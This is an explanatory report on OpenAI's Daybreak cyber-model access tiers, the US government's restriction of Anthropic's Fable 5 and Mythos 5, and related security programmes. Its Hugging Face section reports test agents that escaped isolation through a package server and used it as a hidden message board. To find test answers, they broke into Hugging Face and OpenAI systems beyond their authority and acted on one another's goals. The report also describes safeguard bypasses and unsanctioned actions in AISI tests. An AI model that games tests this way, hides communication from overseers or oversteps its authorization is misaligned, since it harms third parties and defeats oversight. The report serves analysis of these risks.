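OpenAI called the new GPT-5.5-Cyber its strongest model for finding vulnerabilities and helping to patch them. None of the three benchmarks scores patches, and the largest gain was in writing exploits, the skill most useful to an attacker. OpenAI therefore published much better evidence for its claim about finding vulnerabilities than for its claim about patching, though this doesn't show that the model was bad at patching.

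The June version also made a mistaken approval more dangerous, because an attacker who was approved would now gain skills that the public model lacked. That difference in skills made OpenAI's top level a little more like Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI hadn't removed every refusal, though. It later reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests in its internal measure of sensitive cyber work.

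### Access through a vendor or a government

On the same day, OpenAI opened the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. The program let security companies and consultancies, including CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Accenture and IBM, use GPT-5.5 with TAC in the products and services they sold. Their customers would benefit from the model's work, but only the partners would have direct access to the model.

Until then, OpenAI's help page had barred approved organizations from reselling their access, building it into a product or using it on behalf of customers. OpenAI made an exception for the companies it chose for the partner programme.

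OpenAI's later page on the programme, *Daybreak Defense Network*, describes two forms. In a product integration, the vendor builds the model into a tool that performs a limited set of tasks and returns selected results. In a managed service, the vendor's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives what the page calls "the outcome". For example, a small hospital could hire a security company to examine its patient portal. The company's staff would run the model, verify its findings and send the hospital a list of repairs. Nobody at the hospital would need to pass OpenAI's checks or know how to use the model.

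This suits the small hospitals and utilities that OpenAI had hoped in April to reach through intermediaries. It also lets OpenAI vet one vendor instead of hundreds of customers. But OpenAI knows less about whose systems the model is examining, which is why it was wary in April of access through other companies' platforms. It has to trust the vendor to check that the hospital owns the portal. OpenAI said it would work with partners and business customers to give its safeguards more information about the specific systems they protect, which could help. The programme also used GPT-5.5 with TAC as its main model, not GPT-5.5-Cyber, so a vendor's mistake would expose less.

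OpenAI also said that in the previous month it had set up TAC partnerships with the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with EU institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. When Daybreak launched in May, CyberScoop reported that the European Commission was still discussing access with OpenAI. The company described a "growing and trusted partnership" with the British government too. The announcement gives few details about what these partners received, such as which agencies could use which models.

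### Patch the Planet

Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers with no budget for a security vendor. OpenAI and Trail of Bits, which had received one of OpenAI's April grants, started Patch the Planet to help them. OpenAI paid for expert researchers and gave them access to its models. HackerOne, which runs a platform for reporting flaws, and Calif, another grant recipient, also took part.

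OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains how an engagement works. The researchers first ask the maintainers what help they want. They then look for flaws, reproduce each one, discard duplicates and false alarms, and reassess how serious the rest are. They report a flaw only after these steps, usually with a patch if the maintainers want one. The maintainers decide what to accept and when to make the flaw public. Their projects also receive ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, API credits and conditional access to Codex Security.

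More than 30 projects had signed up by the launch. The first five-day sprint covered 19 of them, including Python, the Go programming language and cURL, a tool that many other programs use to transfer data. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs. The researchers filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were already closed with a fix, and submitted 64 sets of proposed changes, 37 of which maintainers had merged. These totals exclude most of the flaws the team reported privately.

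The best example of what the model added is a set of tools for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. The researchers asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed software library, without specifying a method. It built the full set of tools in less than a day instead of reading the source code line by line. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its own experts would have needed two to three weeks. OpenAI's account of the same work gives a longer estimate of "at least several weeks".

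OpenAI also published some of its own discoveries. It found a flaw in Firefox during safety testing of GPT-5.5, and Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that awards researchers prizes for breaking into popular software. Five of the six teams that had registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of potential problems in the Linux kernel and automatically produced working demonstrations for 32 of them.

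### Had the bottleneck moved?

The main claim in OpenAI's June announcement was that the bottleneck in security had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Its main figures came from Codex Security, an agent that had scanned more than 30 million commits (saved changes to code) in over 30,000 codebases since March. According to OpenAI, people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had judged over 500,000 more to be fixed.

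These large numbers don't establish that fixing was the bottleneck. The size of the backlog would show that, but OpenAI didn't give the total number of findings, so readers can't calculate how many were waiting or what share customers had fixed. The automatic count is about seven times the human one, and the announcement doesn't explain how the automatic check confirms that a problem is gone.

OpenAI's count of 500,000 or more fixed flaws probably includes many minor ones. OpenAI reported that during a 30-day period before the March launch, Codex Security found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws in 1.2 million commits. At that rate, 30 million commits would yield about 284,000 serious flaws. The rate may well have changed as new customers joined, so this is only a rough guide. Quartz (2026) also noted a much smaller figure from around the time of the April expansion, when OpenAI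 credited the agent with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities.

Experiments with AI agents even seem to suggest the opposite. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 920 known flaws in open-source projects. When GPT-5.4 was given an input that triggered the flaw and a record of the crash, it wrote a patch that passed their tests 87.1% of the time. When it was given only the code, it found a flaw and proved it with a crash 67.9% of the time, and it successfully patched the flaw in 65.9% of all cases, so it could repair almost everything it found. The gap in patching success between the two conditions was much wider for slightly older models, and Shi and colleagues concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck for agents.

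That contradicts OpenAI only if patching means only writing the patch. Someone also has to check that the flaw is real and the repair is sound, and then get it to users. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of patches stopped the crash without correcting the underlying defect, and they recommend treating an agent's patches as candidates for review. Finding more flaws by spending more money is easier than adding experienced reviewers. When Shi and colleagues removed a $10 spending limit per task, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at finding flaws rose from 39.7% to 66.3%.

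Trail of Bits reached much the same view after its first week. It argued that the labor-intensive part of the work now came after discovery, in confirming a flaw, judging its severity, writing a patch that a maintainer will accept and coordinating disclosure. The company was OpenAI's partner and sells this kind of expert work, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But its engineers manually reviewed every security issue before it reached a maintainer, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models still produced many false positives. Maintainers had also complained to OpenAI before the March launch that they were getting too many low-quality reports.

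So the claim holds up fairly well for open-source projects if the bottleneck is people's time. Repairs can be quick when the reports are good. Trail of Bits privately reported a cluster of problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Not every project could respond that quickly. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year.

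## June to early August 2026: government vetting, the Hugging Face breach and the Astra delay

OpenAI also said in its 22 June announcement that it was working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, on pre-deployment tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. It was also working with two White House offices on a new executive order. Four days later, OpenAI released its next model only to customers whose names it had shared with the government.

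### A voluntary framework, not yet built

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for those models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. The order states that nothing in this section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Under the order, the government's cybersecurity agency also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including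 covered models where appropriate. OpenAI hoped to reach much the same organizations through vendors.

The deadline fell at the start of August, but Anthropic and OpenAI both had powerful models ready in June, so the government dealt with each case as it came up.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic thus adopted the dual-track approach that OpenAI already used.

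Three days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers under a 2018 law to order Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

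The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so what is known of its case comes mostly from officials' later statements. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the administration had let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, choose between fixing the bypass and withdrawing Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports Sacks' account, in which the company put its consumer product ahead of safety. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* gives another reason, a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would better explain why the order singled out foreigners, since Americans could use the bypass just as easily.

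Anthropic replied on the day of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the flaws shown in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a rule of recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

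Anthropic's later tests support the first argument, because every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. The company explained that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers therefore gets answers only to requests within this margin, and doesn't reach the dangerous abilities. This is a good defence against the Amazon report as Anthropic describes it, but it doesn't rule out a bypass that goes further, which Anthropic said somebody would probably find eventually.

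### The open letter

On 14 June, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the restriction. About 100 people had signed by the next day, and SC Media later counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security.

The letter argues that the bypass only let people review code for flaws, which is ordinary defensive work that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi could also do. It says Chinese open models are only months behind the best American ones. It calls for the government to base any restrictions on scientific evidence and apply them through a democratic process.

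Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the restriction, complained that some of the letter's signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, who co-founded the security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradicted each other and that Glasswing already kept Mythos away from most defenders.

Korman had a point, because the letter calls Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If that is true, defenders who switched to GPT-5.5 should have lost little. Anthropic disagreed with its supporters on this, saying Mythos 5 can do this work more effectively than any other model. Fable 5's heavy safeguards had already blocked much security work before the order, so the defenders who lost most were probably the few who had Mythos 5.

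A narrower version of the argument holds despite these objections. If an attacker could get everything in the Amazon report from other models, then withdrawing Fable 5 because of that report deprived defenders of a tool while barely limiting what attackers could do.

### Mythos 5 returns to a government list

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to the Washington Examiner. Glasswing had around 200 members by then, so many of them were still waiting.

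The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

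Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would use it to score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, officials and the company might still have had the dispute, but they would have been arguing about the same question.

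The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes the return of Mythos 5 to vetted defenders as the template for Daybreak's August tiers. The dates don't really fit, because OpenAI had been giving vetted defenders extra access since February. The difference in June was that the government, not the developer, made the final decision about which defenders got access.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's staged release

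Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the model to a small set of approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first such request to an American AI company ahead of a launch. Its source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

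OpenAI began the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models on 26 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

OpenAI complied because it considered this the quickest route to a general release, but it objected to the process. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. OpenAI had similarly argued in April against central decisions about access. But it was still choosing who could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, so it seems to have accepted restricted access for specially permissive models, as long as the general model reached everyone.

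CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the administration approved the launch, but a White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how to release their models.

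On paper the official was right, since the executive order rules out licensing. But the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic's two best models off the market within hours, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. Fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation, though, because Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's withdrawal.

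OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the public version's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this would interfere with some harmless work and let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The stricter safeguards probably made TAC approval more valuable to security workers.

Before the general release, the UK AI Security Institute found that it could bypass Sol's cyber safeguards, so a developer relying on safeguards alone must expect some attackers to get through.

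### The Hugging Face breach

The arguments in June were about who should have access. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without being asked to.

The breached company, Hugging Face, hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, chiefly an unreleased research model it calls Internal Model 1. To prove its exploit worked, each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers it uses with customers.

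The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. They could, however, install software through an internal package server that was itself connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package server. The server gradually becomes an unauthorized message board. |
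| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who respond to the July outage don't know about the board. |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the board, and resumes its cyber tests. The agents set up a new board and get back onto the internet. |
| 9 July | An agent looking for test answers breaks into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. |
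| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face login credentials, then use previously unknown flaws to take over some of the company's servers. |
| 13–19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's research network and gain full control of one cluster of machines. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It begins stopping the tests and connects them to the Hugging Face intrusion. |
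| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. They also got into accounts on four other services. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

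Internal Model 1 did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, played a smaller part. Its agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

### Why the agents kept going

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

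Most of them already had the right flag and could have stopped days earlier. But some had read online that ExploitGym checks whether the intended flaw was used, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's internal version of the test didn't include it, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

Some agents recognized that they might be exceeding their authority. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. Another paused after noting that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face. A third agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not reliably distrust goals they received from one another.

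### A risk that vetting users does not address

Identity checks would not have prevented any of this, because the testers were OpenAI employees with a legitimate purpose and permission to run the test.

The same could happen to an approved Daybreak user. Suppose a security company has a client's permission to test a web server and gives the job to an agent with reduced safeguards. The agent gets stuck, finds a password belonging to the client's software supplier and continues on the supplier's systems. The supplier has now suffered a break-in, even though the security company proved its identity and kept every promise it made to OpenAI. To prevent this, someone has to confine the agent to the systems it has permission to test or notice quickly when it leaves them.

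OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company's system-level guardrails for customers would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary use, but less so for trusted access, where OpenAI relaxes those guardrails for approved defenders.

Other organizations had this problem too. UK AISI, which also tested Sol's safeguards, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models during testing.

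The breach also makes OpenAI's tests of Sol a little less reassuring. OpenAI reported in its system card of 9 July that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. It also warned that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. When OpenAI published the card, Sol agents were already taking part in a real intrusion or were about to. The breach shows what a model like Sol can contribute when many agents pool their work, which a test of separate agents would miss. It doesn't prove that OpenAI should have rated Sol as Critical, since the unreleased model led the attack and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target.

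### What OpenAI disclosed before the August launch

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Sol and a more capable pre-release model, both with reduced refusals, had broken into Hugging Face to get test answers. It called the incident "unprecedented" and said it had tightened controls on its infrastructure, although this slowed its research somewhat. A week later it added that the second model was a prototype never meant for release and that it had deactivated and encrypted it. It had also reported the flaw in the package server to the vendor.

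OpenAI wrote in the same post that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That was true of the activity on its own network, but OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026). By the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems and was reconstructing events with its own open-source models. OpenAI then brought Hugging Face into TAC. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender".

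Two OpenAI employees first described the message board publicly on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. They said agents had left information about vulnerabilities there, which helped the agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI released its full technical report on 26 August, alongside a 91-page outside analysis by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research covering 7 to 13 July. Organizations that applied for the new Daybreak tiers on 10 August therefore did so before OpenAI had published its full explanation of how its controls had failed.

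### The Astra delay

On 7 August, two days after the Black Hat talk, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra, an upcoming model. The night before, it had concluded from expert judgement and the previous few days' tests that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also said that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach.

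OpenAI had found enough evidence that it could no longer be confident Astra fell short of the Critical threshold, but it had not concluded that Astra met it. It had used the same reasoning in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. Some press coverage missed this distinction. On 10 August, Axios wrote that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", but OpenAI did not say that it believed this until 1 September, after more tests.

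OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Automated monitors would read the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including in training and tests, and could trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. OpenAI planned to recommend security controls to outside testers and to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model.

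The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development once a model is confirmed as Critical. OpenAI's response was milder, which was defensible while the rating was uncertain. The new measures also addressed some of the failures in July, when agents reached the internet from a supposedly isolated test and OpenAI took days to notice.

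## 10 August 2026: what Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red allow and require

Three days after it slowed work on Astra, OpenAI reorganized access to the cyber-capable models it offered. It told most defenders to start with Daybreak Blue and reserved its new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for Daybreak Red.

### The two tiers and the levels they replaced

The tiers match the access levels OpenAI set out in May fairly closely:

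| From 10 August | Level in May | Main model | Intended work | What OpenAI relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default use, outside Daybreak | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | General use, including ordinary programming | Nothing |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.5 with TAC | GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding vulnerabilities, secure code review, malware analysis, responding to break-ins, checking patches | System-level screening of cyber requests |
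| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Authorized vulnerability research, exploit validation, and security testing such as penetration testing | Many of the model's own trained refusals as well |

OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue* describes the name as an alias, so a program that requests Daybreak Blue gets GPT-5.6 Sol with different safeguards.

Blue was therefore mostly a new name and a newer model. OpenAI recommends it for nearly the same work as it did GPT-5.5 with TAC. OpenAI also renamed TAC itself, which its help pages now call "Daybreak Access".

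The top tier, Daybreak Red, changed more. Its model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was new, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse less and to do some specialized tasks better. OpenAI told customers in August that neither TAC membership nor approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber gave access to Daybreak Red. A researcher who had passed the stricter check for GPT-5.5-Cyber could keep using it as a "legacy" model but had to apply again for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Reapplying was inconvenient but reasonable, since OpenAI had vetted that researcher for a model that still refused many sensitive requests.

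OpenAI illustrated the difference with an example in which a user asks for a Mac program that gets past the operating system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome, which can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses, both with its normal safeguards and in Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refuses, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answers.

A red team might use such a program to show a client what an intruder could reach from one employee's laptop, while a thief might use it to take over the employee's accounts. In May, OpenAI listed credential theft among the malicious activities its safeguards would still block under TAC. By August, a Red user could get help with something technically very similar, so OpenAI was relying on its vetting to distinguish red teams from thieves.

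Blue makes little difference to requests of this kind. By OpenAI's internal measure, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them by default and 2.0% in Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue must therefore be useful mainly for more routine work that the screening had blocked by mistake.

Red also covers testing live systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that customers can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber to find weak points in the live systems an organization depends on, but according to OpenAI's announcement, that limit applies to GPT-5.6 Sol.

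Which tier covers a simple exploit for a known flaw is less clear. In May, OpenAI showed GPT-5.5 with TAC writing one so that a defender could check a fix. In August it assigned exploit validation to Red, and by November its overview of Daybreak also listed "proof-of-concept exploit development" under Red. But OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide that tells most teams to start with Blue, suggests that new customers check their access by requesting an exploit for the web-framework flaw from the May example. It warns that the model may refuse. A Blue user can probably get such an exploit some of the time, but not reliably enough to plan a project around it.

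### How much screening Blue removes

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Daybreak Blue "removes those guardrails", referring to its system-level safeguards. In the November overview, it wrote that "most existing safeguards and usage policies continue to apply" under Blue.

These statements are hard to reconcile if "those guardrails" means all the screening outside the model. A later tightening cannot fully explain the difference, because OpenAI had already warned approved customers in its August troubleshooting page that they might see system-level messages that "block, slow, or reroute a request", as well as refusals from the model. It listed several possible reasons, including that a request looked high-risk or was too ambiguous. The announcement also describes Blue's safeguards as "tailored to authorized defensive security work", which implies that some remain.

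Most likely, Blue switches off the cyber screening that most often interferes with defenders' work, but keeps some blocks on riskier requests, along with monitoring, the usage rules and the model's trained refusals. That would also fit the May version of TAC, in which classifiers still blocked some of approved users' requests, but fewer than before. OpenAI hasn't published a list of the classifiers it turns off, so nobody outside the company can check how much screening remains. The help pages are the safer guide for a security team. If a model stops halfway through an investigation, the cause may be a safeguard that Blue never removed.

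### What an applicant goes through

OpenAI opened both tiers to approved individuals and organizations in August, but later closed the Red application to individuals. Individuals and organizations apply through different routes.

Under the process OpenAI described in November, a freelance researcher who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They turn on Advanced Account Security, register at least two secure ways of signing in, save their recovery keys and sign in again. They then verify their identity and choose a physical security key to use with Daybreak.

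They must also agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy. Like TAC's original terms, it prohibits attacks on information systems and work beyond what a client has permitted. This agreement is probably one of the legal attestations OpenAI requires, though organizations may have to make others.

OpenAI then reviews the request, including the risks and the intended use, and someone who completes every step can still get a refusal.

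An organization has more to arrange. Suppose a hospital group wants its security team to use Daybreak. According to the onboarding guide, it goes through these stages:

1. **Application.** The group fills in a form. OpenAI may ask about its security skills, the work it wants to do and the OpenAI account it plans to use.
2. **Business check.** Persona, the company that also checks individuals' identity documents, emails the group's contact to verify the business.
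3. **Review.** OpenAI carries out its own checks and decides whether the group qualifies for Blue, Red or both.
4. **Switching on.** Approval changes nothing by itself. An administrator has to turn Daybreak on, either for a named project that uses the API or for chosen staff in the group's ChatGPT and Codex workspace.
5. **First use.** OpenAI recommends a small defensive job, with one person named to run it and another to review the results.

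The controls for individual projects were an improvement for large customers. In June, OpenAI had told applicants to keep a separate organization or workspace for security work if their existing one also served customers. If the hospital group runs a chatbot for patients on OpenAI's API, the new controls let it turn on Daybreak for an internal code-scanning project and leave the chatbot under the standard safeguards. A patient, or somebody pretending to be one, then can't reach the less restricted version through the chatbot. In August, OpenAI was still moving some customers from the old arrangement.

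The individual route worked less smoothly. According to OpenAI's August troubleshooting page, applicants could neither retry nor appeal a failed verification, and support staff could not explain the result. OpenAI also reported that it had corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed some individuals' access to Blue. It apologized for the disruption and called it "our error", but the people affected had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI didn't explain the problem, which may have led it to approve accounts it should have rejected.

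*Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes another difficulty. The user had belonged to TAC since April, but their work email address didn't qualify for Advanced Account Security. OpenAI support suggested a personal address. The user opened a new account, passed Persona's identity check and then got a message saying that OpenAI could not verify them or that the account was ineligible.

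This is one person's account, but OpenAI's rules make the first part easy to believe. According to the November version of its troubleshooting page, OpenAI doesn't offer Advanced Account Security on enterprise-managed accounts. Yet it requires the setting from anyone who has Blue as an individual, even if they also belong to a business workspace. Someone whose employer manages their account but hasn't joined Daybreak could easily need a setting that their account doesn't offer. By November, OpenAI let some applicants try verification again.

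### What each control can stop

OpenAI wrote in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misuse could come from an approved user who lied or from a thief using an honest user's account. Misalignment here means that the model itself does something nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face a month earlier. Different controls deal with these dangers:

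| Control | Main danger it addresses | Status on 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or business verification | Dishonest user | Required |
| Legal attestations and approved-use limits | Dishonest user | Required |
| Hardware security key | Stolen account | Required for individuals from 1 September |
| Automatic review of an agent's actions | Misbehaving agent | Strongly encouraged |
| Isolation and a defined scope | Misbehaving agent | Recommended |
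| Monitoring | All three | In use, with improvements promised "in the coming weeks" |

OpenAI made the controls on people compulsory and mostly left the controls on agents to its customers. This is odd so soon after the July breach, in which every person involved had permission to run the test. The reason is partly practical, since OpenAI can check a passport but can't easily inspect a customer's network. However, it could have made automatic review compulsory for approved accounts, at least in its own Codex app.

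The August announcement repeated OpenAI's already public rule on hardware-backed passkeys. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported on 12 July that individual TAC members without one would return to default access on 1 September. OpenAI's later help pages gave existing users until 1 October.

The rule was stricter than the one from June. At its April launch, Advanced Account Security also accepted passkeys stored in software, which a phone or password manager may copy between devices. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have at least one physical key whose secret can't leave the device, and it checks the key's model at registration. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard these keys use, reported that OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

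OpenAI explained its reasoning in an email to individual members, which Liu reproduced in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*. OpenAI warned that access to more permissive models could make members' accounts "more attractive targets for threat actors".

The physical keys protect sign-in, but they do much less if malware is already running on the researcher's computer. They also don't protect an API key, the string of characters that a program sends with each request, because anyone who has the string can generally use it without a physical device. OpenAI later reduced this risk for GPT-6 Cyber by requiring customers, by default, to list the network addresses from which they would use the model through the API.

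**Automatic review.** Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has several permission settings. By default, the agent can read and edit files in its own workspace and asks the user before going further. With auto-review, an automated reviewer handles these requests instead. With full access, the agent doesn't need approval. OpenAI was now encouraging Daybreak customers to stop using full access, partly by changing the app's defaults.

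In the earlier example, an agent testing a client's web server finds a password belonging to the client's software supplier. With auto-review on, the agent's attempt to connect to the supplier could go first to the reviewer, which could block it. But OpenAI says the reviewer blocks actions with a significant risk of "destructive behavior", and logging in to read a few files may not look destructive. Organizations can customize the review policy, so the security company could add a rule against contacting any system outside the contract. OpenAI's interface also warns that auto-review can make mistakes.

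OpenAI advised customers to run security work in controlled environments with no access to the open internet or sensitive production systems, and to test the boundaries of those environments regularly. It also told them to specify which systems and actions they had authorized, and to enforce those limits through Codex's permission settings.

The advice about testing boundaries addresses the kind of failure that happened in July, when agents got out of a supposedly isolated environment through its package server. A customer who only read the settings of such an environment might well have thought it was isolated.

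The advice about production systems is harder to follow in Red, which OpenAI intends partly for tests of live systems. A tester hired by a bank to examine its live website can't work in an environment cut off from that website. The tester can still block every other address, limit what the agent may do and watch it work. A precise scope and close supervision then have to provide most of the protection that isolation would have given.

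**Monitoring** is the only control in the table that could catch all three kinds of trouble, but the August announcement gave few details about it. OpenAI promised improvements within weeks and said it was prioritizing alignment training and testing for upcoming Daybreak models, but neither promise did much for customers who started using GPT-5.6-Cyber that day.

### Partners and their customers

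Also on 10 August, OpenAI extended the partner programme it opened in June. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names consultancies and service firms such as Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC, and security and network companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Cloudflare.

Several of these companies, including Cisco, had joined in June, as ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* reported. IBM (2026) had already launched a service that uses OpenAI's models to find and confirm vulnerabilities in clients' applications. The important change was that partners could now apply for Blue or Red, depending on the work, instead of mainly using GPT-5.5 with TAC. This meant a consultancy could use GPT-5.6-Cyber in a client's penetration test.

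As before, only the partner gets direct access to the model. The partner agrees the limits of the job with the client and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. OpenAI says only that safeguards for this work "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the job.
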